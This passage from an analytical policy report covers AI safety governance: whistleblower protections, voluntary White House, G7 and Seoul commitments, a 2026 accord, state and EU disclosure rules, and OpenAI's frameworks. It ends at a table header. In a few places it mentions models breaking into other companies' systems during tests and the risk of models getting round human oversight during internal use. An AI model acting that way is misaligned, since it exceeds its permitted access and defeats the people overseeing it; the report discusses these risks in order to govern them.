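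Luskin proposes a different addition, which would protect people who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. For example, it would have covered staff who objected to the rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024, if the rush broke OpenAI's rules. In California, SB 53 now does much of this by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it doesn't cover procedures that a company keeps internal.

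### Three people report the same danger

Suppose a large developer's new model can guide a novice through making a virus that could kill thousands of people. The company has tested the model, described the results accurately and followed its framework. It plans to release the model with safeguards it considers adequate. Three people reasonably believe that the safeguards will fail, and each tells a government authority that the relevant law recognises.

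The first is a researcher on the company's safety team. The second is an engineer who builds the company's payment system and saw the test results in a shared folder. The third is an evaluator who tested the model under a contract between the company and a separate testing organisation, which pays the evaluator's salary. The company dismisses the two employees and has the evaluator removed from the project. The table assumes that each person works where the law in question applies, and that the two employees told a supervisor first.

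| Law | Safety researcher | Payments engineer | Contracted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No protection, because nobody deceived investors | No protection, for the same reason | No protection, for the same reason |
| California's general law | No protection, because the company broke no law | No protection, for the same reason | No protection, and contractors are outside the law anyway |
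| California's SB 53 | Protection, with a favourable burden of proof and a possible court order to stop the retaliation | Probably none, because the job does not involve managing serious incidents | None, because the evaluator is not the developer's employee |
| New York's section 740 | Protection, including reinstatement and lost pay | The same protection as the researcher | Probably none against the developer, though a self-employed evaluator could qualify |
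| EU directive | Protection only if the company's conduct also breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | The same as the researcher | The same as the researcher |
| Federal bill, if Congress passed it | Protection if the researcher reasonably believes the company's response is inadequate | The same as the researcher | None against the developer, though a self-employed evaluator could qualify |
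| Federal bill with the July 2026 amendments | Protection for reporting the danger itself | The same as the researcher | Protection, with a right to sue the developer |

In California, the engineer could be fired for telling the attorney general or a manager about the virus, because SB 53 doesn't protect either report when it comes from someone outside the safety staff. If the company had skipped a test that its framework required, the engineer could safely report the omission, even if it mattered far less than the danger from the virus. An engineer in the company's New York office could safely report the danger itself.

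The evaluator still has a job, but may have lost access to the model and future work with the company. In the United States, only the amended federal bill would clearly provide a remedy for those losses. Until Congress passes such a law, evaluators have to negotiate their protection in advance, as Transluce did when it secured the right to take concerns directly to OpenAI's safety committee.

Even the researcher, who has the best protection in California, might win the case without affecting the release, because officials may lack clear power to act on the warning. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

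## Promises to governments and whether companies kept them

A government can ask AI developers for promises even where no law limits what they may release. AI companies have made four main sets of promises about safety: to the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None of them sets a penalty for breaking a promise, and for many of the individual promises it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

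### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models before major releases, with help from outside experts. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and to publish reports on what their models could do and how they had tested them. The remaining commitments covered the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

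Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. This left a large gap, because a company slightly behind its rivals could release its best model without the commitments applying. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

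The G7 governments published their code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting incidents, and disclosing policies on governance and risk. Companies did not sign the code as they had signed the White House commitments. Instead, they can report how they apply it through a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched in February 2025. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies, but it doesn't audit what they report.

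At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and, where appropriate, during training. Each would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also promised to assign responsibility for this work internally, to be open with the public about how they carried it out, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. One promise had a deadline, unlike most of the White House commitments. Each company was to publish its safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

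### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They gave each of the 16 companies a 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that the company had met it by the end of 2024, and a 0 if they did not. They accepted only material that the companies had published themselves. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements.

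For model weight security, for example, the researchers asked whether a company stores the weights in a suitably secure environment, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. OpenAI had published evidence for the first and third indicators but not the second, so it scored 2 out of 3, or 67%. Anthropic and Microsoft also met two indicators each, Amazon and Google met one each, and the other eleven companies met none. Together, the companies scored 8 out of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%.

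The paper also gives a higher average for this commitment, 23%. The two figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables. With either figure, this commitment has the lowest average of the eight.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
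| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% | Two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Two companies shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Two companies covered all the listed risks |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
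| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

OpenAI had the highest overall score, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

These totals are a poor measure of how safe a company is because every indicator counts equally. Supporting education about AI earns as much as having a programme to catch employees who steal models. Public reporting accounts for almost a quarter of the points, which favours companies that publish a lot.

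### What a low score means

A company can score zero without having broken its promise. The commitment on public reporting was the only one in which companies agreed to publish evidence of what they had done. A company with an excellent programme for detecting insider threats might keep it quiet, partly because describing it could help a thief, and would then score the same as a company with no programme. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so others could probably say more without much risk.

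Some companies also scored zero on promises that hardly applied to them. Several signatories do not mainly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta scored zero on weight security, but it had released the weights of its leading models for anyone to download.

High scores can also be misleading. Half the companies had no models that produced audio or images, and most of these got full marks for labelling because they had nothing to label. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a positive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

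Vague wording made it harder to judge whether companies had kept their promises. For example, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without explaining what an empowered team would look like. Wang and colleagues decided that a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. That reading is sensible, but a company could reasonably choose a less demanding one. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a main reason. A company and its critics will probably disagree more often than two scorers using the same rubric.

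Companies have already used this room for interpretation. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it had kept its promise on outside reporting. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta argued that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, and required more than public disclosure to give credit for information sharing.

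The study also can't establish whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies scored 41%. The seven original signatories also scored much higher than those that joined in September 2023. Both groups of signatories had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the original signatories' existing practices. If so, the leading companies may have promised the White House largely what they were already doing.

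### How companies complied with the Seoul commitments

No official body appears to have published a company-by-company check on the Seoul commitments. However, the promise to publish a safety framework is easy to test because it had a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. In March, METR counted twelve published frameworks, while the commitments had twenty signatories. At least eight companies had therefore missed the deadline, including Mistral, the leading French developer.

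xAI did publish something in time, but it was a draft, which the company said it would revise within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline. The finished framework appeared in August.

Besides publishing a framework, the companies had agreed at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their limit. Yet several of the frameworks that METR compared lacked conditions for halting development or lacked them for halting deployment. Those companies may have intended to stop, but an outsider could not tell from their frameworks when they should.

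The promise of openness is harder to test. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short first report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The criticism was reasonable, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model. But the commitments required transparency without saying that a report had to come out on the day of release, so Google could defend the delay without disputing the facts.

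The commitments also let each company decide which risks to cover. Eleven months after the Seoul summit, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its framework, and nothing in the agreement prevented that.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) put the text at under 400 words.

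Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that each company agreed to establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
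3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This closely resembles the three lines model that other industries use for internal audit, with an outside check added. It is better designed than the 2023 commitments because it covers training as well as release and assigns people to check whether the controls work. Covering training matters after a year in which models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

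The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. The company also decides what its controls should achieve. The board committee's listed duties don't include approving or stopping a release, so the committee could be much weaker than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

The companies had a large part in writing the accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea at a state dinner the week before, discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

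At first, the accord had no deadlines, penalties or overseer. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it. They also note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what it required.

Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It warned companies to report incidents: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That sounds like a threat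 of enforcement, though the accord itself gives the task force no means of enforcement.

Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
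| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in basic company standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a meeting at which independent directors check whether it is following the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are a real improvement, but the companies have promised only modest steps by then. They only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no findings for a year and still have kept its promise.

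The auditor's job also became less clear. In September, the auditor was supposed to assess whether a company's controls work. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers instead to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". A company might meet that description by paying someone to test its models, which would not show whether its staff follow the controls.

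It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept the accord, because none of the deadlines has passed. OpenAI has made the most publicly visible progress. It presented its November embedded assessments as fulfilling part of the agreement, and it already had an independent board committee. METR's work inside Anthropic is weaker evidence of compliance, because it began in August, before the accord existed. The board committee may be the biggest change for Google, Meta and xAI, whose 2025 frameworks gave no such committee explicit power to stop a release.

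### Voluntary access before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government early access to "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes these as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones now available. Much of the order concerns defending government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also sets a series of 30- and 60-day deadlines for federal agencies, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

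The administration went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but would not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would receive a model up to 30 days before its public release. A second Fortune (2026) article, citing Axios, reported that the model would stay in a high-security environment during that time, with detailed records of who used it and limited access even for the developer's employees.

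The limit on employees could be the most useful part. As that article notes, it would affect internal deployment, which most AI rules barely address. But it would apply only once the company had submitted the model, and staff might already have been using the model for weeks by then.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or which results would concern officials. Fortune found that companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

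Formally, a developer can ignore the framework, because the order states that it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this is not so in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. The Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

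The argument for calling this licensing is that a developer now knows the government can take a model off the market, and what it would lose if that happened. Refusing a nominally voluntary review by the same government would therefore be reckless. If every major developer submits its models and waits for objections, the result is much the same as if the law required permission.

The point about the incentive seems right, but the evidence for a working licensing system is weaker. The government acted against Anthropic before the framework existed, so it was not punishing a refusal to take part. No developer is publicly known to have declined a review and then lost the right to release a model. The episode shows that the government can block a release, but not that it will do so whenever a company fails to cooperate.

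If it is a licensing system, it lacks some of the usual protections. An applicant for an ordinary licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Here, the government judges a developer's model by an unpublished standard, and the public can't tell whether it approved the model because it was safe or for some other reason. The accord is public, but a company that ignores it faces no set consequence.

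### Are voluntary commitments worth having?

The administration argues for cooperation over regulation, an approach the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Its most obvious advantage is speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed agreement in about a week, while Congress has passed none of the main federal bills on AI safety. But action may not follow as quickly. The accord's first deadline comes three months after the signing, and California's SB 53 also took effect three months after the governor signed it.

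Voluntary commitments also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal before anyone knows which works best, and apply the same practice in several countries. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The Seoul agreement also brought together American, Chinese, Korean and French companies, which few laws could do.

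The strongest argument for these promises is that they can become laws, as the promise to publish safety frameworks did in California and New York. Legislators there could copy a commitment that leading companies had already accepted. The accord allows for the same outcome: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

The main objection is that a company can stop keeping a promise when it becomes expensive, which is when the promise matters most. It can also decline to sign, as Microsoft and Amazon did. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to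 the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Pascal's "only" is too strong, because the Seoul frameworks gave California something to write into law. But the history suggests that a promise is most useful when a law follows it. Wang and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better for AI, since both are so new. The risk is that governments treat a promise as a reason not to legislate. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

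### What makes a promise checkable

Whether a promise remains voluntary or becomes law, someone has to be able to tell when a company has broken it. If a developer promises only to "support outside safety testing", it could claim that a small academic grant counts as support. To prevent this, the promise has to name a specific duty, such as having an outside organisation test whether every new flagship model can help people develop biological weapons.

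The company could then answer that it intends to run the tests but hasn't started, so the promise also needs a date. If the company says it ran the tests but can't show anyone the results, the promise should have required evidence, such as a signed report from the tester. Finally, the company could produce a report that nobody outside can interpret, so someone with the right expertise and access has to check it, and they should not depend on the company's approval.

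Judged on these four features, the promises look like this:

| Promise | Duty | Date | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Specific in places, such as limiting access to weights, but often vague | No deadlines | Required only for public reporting | None |
| G7 code with OECD reporting | Eleven broad actions | Reporting rounds | The company's own answers | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Clear on publishing a framework, looser on the rest | February 2025 for the framework | The framework itself | None official, though outsiders could count frameworks |
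| White House accord, with the December dates | Four layers, whose content each company decides | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Reports to the board | An external auditor and a board committee |
| Access before release | Give the government the model | Up to 30 days before release | The model itself | The government, using unpublished criteria |

Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that commitments define what evidence is sufficient, fit each company's role, and require a public report, perhaps six months later, on what the company did. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments alongside the actions it has taken. Anthropic is still judging its own performance, but the page gives critics specific claims to dispute.

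A few additions could make the accord's third layer checkable. Each company could promise that, by 30 June 2027, an auditor chosen by its board committee will have examined whether every required control was working for each model that its staff or customers used in the previous six months. It could also promise to publish the auditor's conclusion and a list of anything the auditor asked to see but could not. A company that broke these promises could not blame vague wording, but it would face no penalty unless a law or contract provided one.

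The companies' actual promise is much easier to keep. From 1 January, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. A company that declines to answer may still have kept its promise, because it agreed to hire an auditor but did not promise to name one.

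## What developers publish about their internal governance

Frontier developers describe how they govern themselves mainly in safety frameworks, model reports, risk reports and securities filings. Most of this disclosure used to be voluntary, but California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks and model reports since January 2026. A false statement in any of the four kinds of document can now have legal consequences.

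### Four kinds of document

A safety framework explains how a company intends to assess and reduce severe risks. California requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year. Regulators, researchers and competitors read frameworks, as do employees who want to know which rules to follow. Because a framework describes intentions, even a very detailed one doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

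Companies publish a model report when they release a new model, to explain to customers, journalists and researchers how they tested it. They don't publish reports on models they keep for themselves. Many reports also contain little about the weeks when staff used the model before its release, though OpenAI's recent system cards have a section on this.

A risk report covers a company's models and practices together. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August. A company can publish a risk report without releasing a model, so the report can discuss models that no customer has used. It also draws on sensitive evidence, some of which the company removes from the public version.

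A company makes a securities filing when it wants to sell shares to the public, and regularly after it lists on a stock exchange. Investors use filings to estimate what the company is worth. A risk belongs in a filing if it could affect that estimate, so a company might leave out a serious risk to the public that would cost shareholders little.

In June 2026, OpenAI's monitors were not running on its cybersecurity tests, and none of these documents would necessarily have revealed this. A framework might have committed OpenAI to such monitoring without showing whether it was switched on. No model report was due until a release, and OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform. A risk report could have mentioned the gap, but only if the people writing it knew about it.

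### What each law requires

California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act, contained in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), share much of their wording. The European rules work differently. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies that sign it must give to the AI Office, and how much of that the public should see.

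| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, with no minimum revenue |
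| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Framework | Public | Public | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Public by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | The same | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary on the same condition |
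| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The same | The full framework and model report, and incident reports |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything another law protects | The same | From public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; from the AI Office's model report, only what national security laws require |

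The American laws require companies to disclose more to the public than the Code does, but the Code requires much more disclosure to the regulator. A model report under the Code must include every test result relevant to systemic risk, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection prevents the company from picking only flattering examples, and an expert reading them may notice that a model failed a test because it misunderstood the question. The company must also justify accepting the risk, describe how it made the decision, and outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months.

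In California, by contrast, a large developer can summarise its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. These facts would help a customer choose a product but reveal almost nothing about governance.

European readers may get even less. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company makes that judgment first. No summary is necessary for a model at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. The AI Office can also let a company acting in good faith submit its full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company immediately sends an interim report justifying the release.

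The two state laws differ in ways that could become important. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. In California, a developer can replace the quarterly schedule for its internal-use summaries with another reasonable one by notifying the state, but in New York the regulator has to agree. New York's regulator can also require companies to publish more than the law lists.

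New York will also publish a list of large developers. This should solve a problem LawAI found in California, where outsiders often cannot tell which companies the law covers. To get on the list, a company files a statement naming its main owners, which it must renew every two years. The act keeps contact details off the published list but doesn't make clear whether the public will see the owners' names.

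### When a published promise becomes a duty

Both state laws require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a company committed in its framework to finishing its biological risk tests before every release, and then launched a model with two tests outstanding, it would have broken the law, even though neither state has a general rule requiring those tests before release.

If the company had promised to finish the tests "where appropriate", it could say that a delay was not appropriate. The duty is therefore only as strict as the company's wording. A company also has 30 days to publish a change, which seems to let it work under a weaker rule for up to a month before anyone outside knows.

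The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid by careful drafting. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban could plausibly cover a blog post or an executive's interview, because it is not limited to documents the law requires. A company that skipped a test might not violate the ban by staying silent about it, but would if it claimed to have completed all its tests.

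The act exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This seems right, since measurements of AI models are often uncertain and a developer should not face a lawsuit for an honest mistake. But the state may then need internal messages to show what the company knew. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which apply only to large developers.

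A company that redacts a required document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

The European Code is not a law, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. Signatories must still assess at least once a year whether they have kept to their frameworks, record any failures and plan how to correct them. When the Code was new, the European Commission said in its *General FAQ* that if companies signed but could not implement everything at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them to comply.

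### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The table takes seven of OpenAI's statements in the document and asks what evidence would prove each one false.

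| What OpenAI states | What would show it to be false | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| It has ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for information security | The lack of a valid certificate | Customers and other outsiders who ask for the certificate |
| It publishes material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | A material change that it did not publish in time | Staff; outsiders only if the change becomes visible |
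| It assesses the framework at least every 12 months | A year without an assessment | Staff and regulators, since OpenAI does not promise to publish the result |
| It decides every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models | Six months without a decision | Staff and the AI Office |
| It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" | An internal finding that the risk was too high, followed by a release without further safeguards | Staff, or an investigator with the documents |
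| It decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold partly by "holistic judgment" | Hardly anything | Almost nobody |
| It "may" ask outside experts for advice | Nothing | Nobody |

Most checkable promises concern paperwork and dates. This is partly unavoidable, because it is much easier to say in advance when a review will take place than what its conclusion should be. But a company could keep every dated promise and still accept far too much risk.

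The promise about acceptable risk is the most important one in the table. OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable and does not give a numerical limit, so an outsider could not prove a breach just by arguing that a model is too dangerous. An internal memo could provide proof if it showed that OpenAI had ignored its own conclusion.

The definitions of dangerous abilities are somewhat firmer. OpenAI defines three tiers of risk for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The test for the top cyber tier is nearly the same as the one for the Critical rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, and it includes working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". An evaluator with access to the model could check whether it meets this test, though people might disagree about how many systems count as "many".

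In the August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches a cyber tier if it can solve 50% of hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This threshold is precise enough that two evaluators could run the same challenges and compare their results. METR offers the document to illustrate how to meet the legal requirements, not as its view of what would be safe. A precise threshold can still be a poor one, for example if a model does well in challenges but badly against real defences.

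OpenAI's public summary omits at least one potentially useful item, an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The Code requires a framework to include this estimate, and the AI Office should receive it. Publishing a rough range of dates would help governments prepare and would reveal little to an attacker.

### Which OpenAI framework is binding

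OpenAI wrote its two frameworks for different purposes, though they overlap. The newer one follows legal definitions and covers only models above the legal computing thresholds. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach, and some of its promises go beyond what the law requires.

The most striking difference is that the newer document does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt work on a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate protections. It allows development to continue when the remaining risk is acceptable, and its clearest prohibition is on deployment.

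SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has declared that this is the newer document, not the older Preparedness Framework. The company could therefore argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework would not break the law. California could reasonably reply that the act covers the Preparedness Framework too, because it defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The newer document also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions, and OpenAI writes that the two together describe its practices.

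A court might accept either argument. Until a court rules, OpenAI's staff cannot be sure that reporting a breach of the Preparedness Framework counts as reporting a breach of the law, which affects the protection they get. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating that both documents are part of its legal framework.

### Reporting on internal use

OpenAI's newer framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to models that only the company's staff use, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. It doesn't make clear which cases those are. The Preparedness Framework is clearer, because it requires a review of some agents that are used only inside the company.

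Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide to what a company should report about its internal use of AI. They found that California, New York and the EU all expect developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, and they designed a single format that would satisfy all three. The guide is mainly for companies' own safety and evaluation teams, but regulators and auditors could use it to recognise a poor report.

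Under the guide, a developer would write a report each time it gave staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. The developer would describe the safeguards and the remaining risk, and argue that internal use was safe. To keep the work manageable, the report could generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due when Anthropic's staff got access, six weeks before the announcement.

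SB 53 is less demanding. The regular summaries that developers send the state cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify how often developers must make an assessment or what it should contain. A developer that made few assessments, or only cursory ones, would have little to summarise.

The European Code requires a company to send the AI Office a model report describing how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or test other models. But the company doesn't have to send the report until the model goes on the market, by which time it may have been using the model internally for months.

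The public will not see the Californian summaries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures and made them confidential. Their stated reason was that the information could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. Officials may show the summaries only to colleagues who need to see them.

That is a good reason for hiding some of the material, but not all of it. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to send details about insider threats mainly to regulators, because a description of how a company watches its staff could help a thief. But a company could disclose how long staff had used a model before its first full safety review, or whether monitors covered all internal use, without helping an attacker much. Anthropic's public risk reports show that a company can publish something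 about these subjects, even if it leaves out a lot.

### How investor disclosure adds liability

The consequences of a claim depend on the type of document it appears in. For example, Anthropic understated how much AI was speeding up research in its August 2026 risk report, as METR pointed out. In its November share-sale filing, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models.

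A misleading risk report could violate SB 53, but a claim made reasonably and in good faith would not. The rules for selling shares are stricter. Once a company's registration statement takes effect, people who buy shares in the public offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the statement is false about something important or omits a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

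Directors and the executives who sign the filing can also be liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. This gives them a personal reason to ask whether the safety statements are accurate. A director who might accept a reassuring briefing at an ordinary board meeting may want to see the evidence before signing.

Forecasts, such as Anthropic's statement about what it expects of future models, also carry legal risk. American law often protects companies whose predictions prove wrong if they included suitable warnings, but that statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings. Courts may still consider clear warnings when deciding whether a filing misled anyone.

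Anthropic may have become more candid because it was addressing investors, and the timing fits. But METR had also published its criticism shortly before the filing, and the company may have learned more since August. The evidence does not show which of these explains the change.

Investor lawsuits are seriously limited as a safety mechanism because they compensate people who lost money on shares. A misleading statement that endangers the public without hurting the share price may lead to no damages. The threat of a lawsuit also encourages companies to list every conceivable danger. Readers of a filing that lists fifty risks may learn little about which ones worry the company's staff, even if the filing is legally safe.

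### Grading the companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports. They also sent the companies 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began.

The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, from A+ to F, against a fixed scale. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

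| Company | Overall | Score | Governance and accountability | Current harms | Information sharing |
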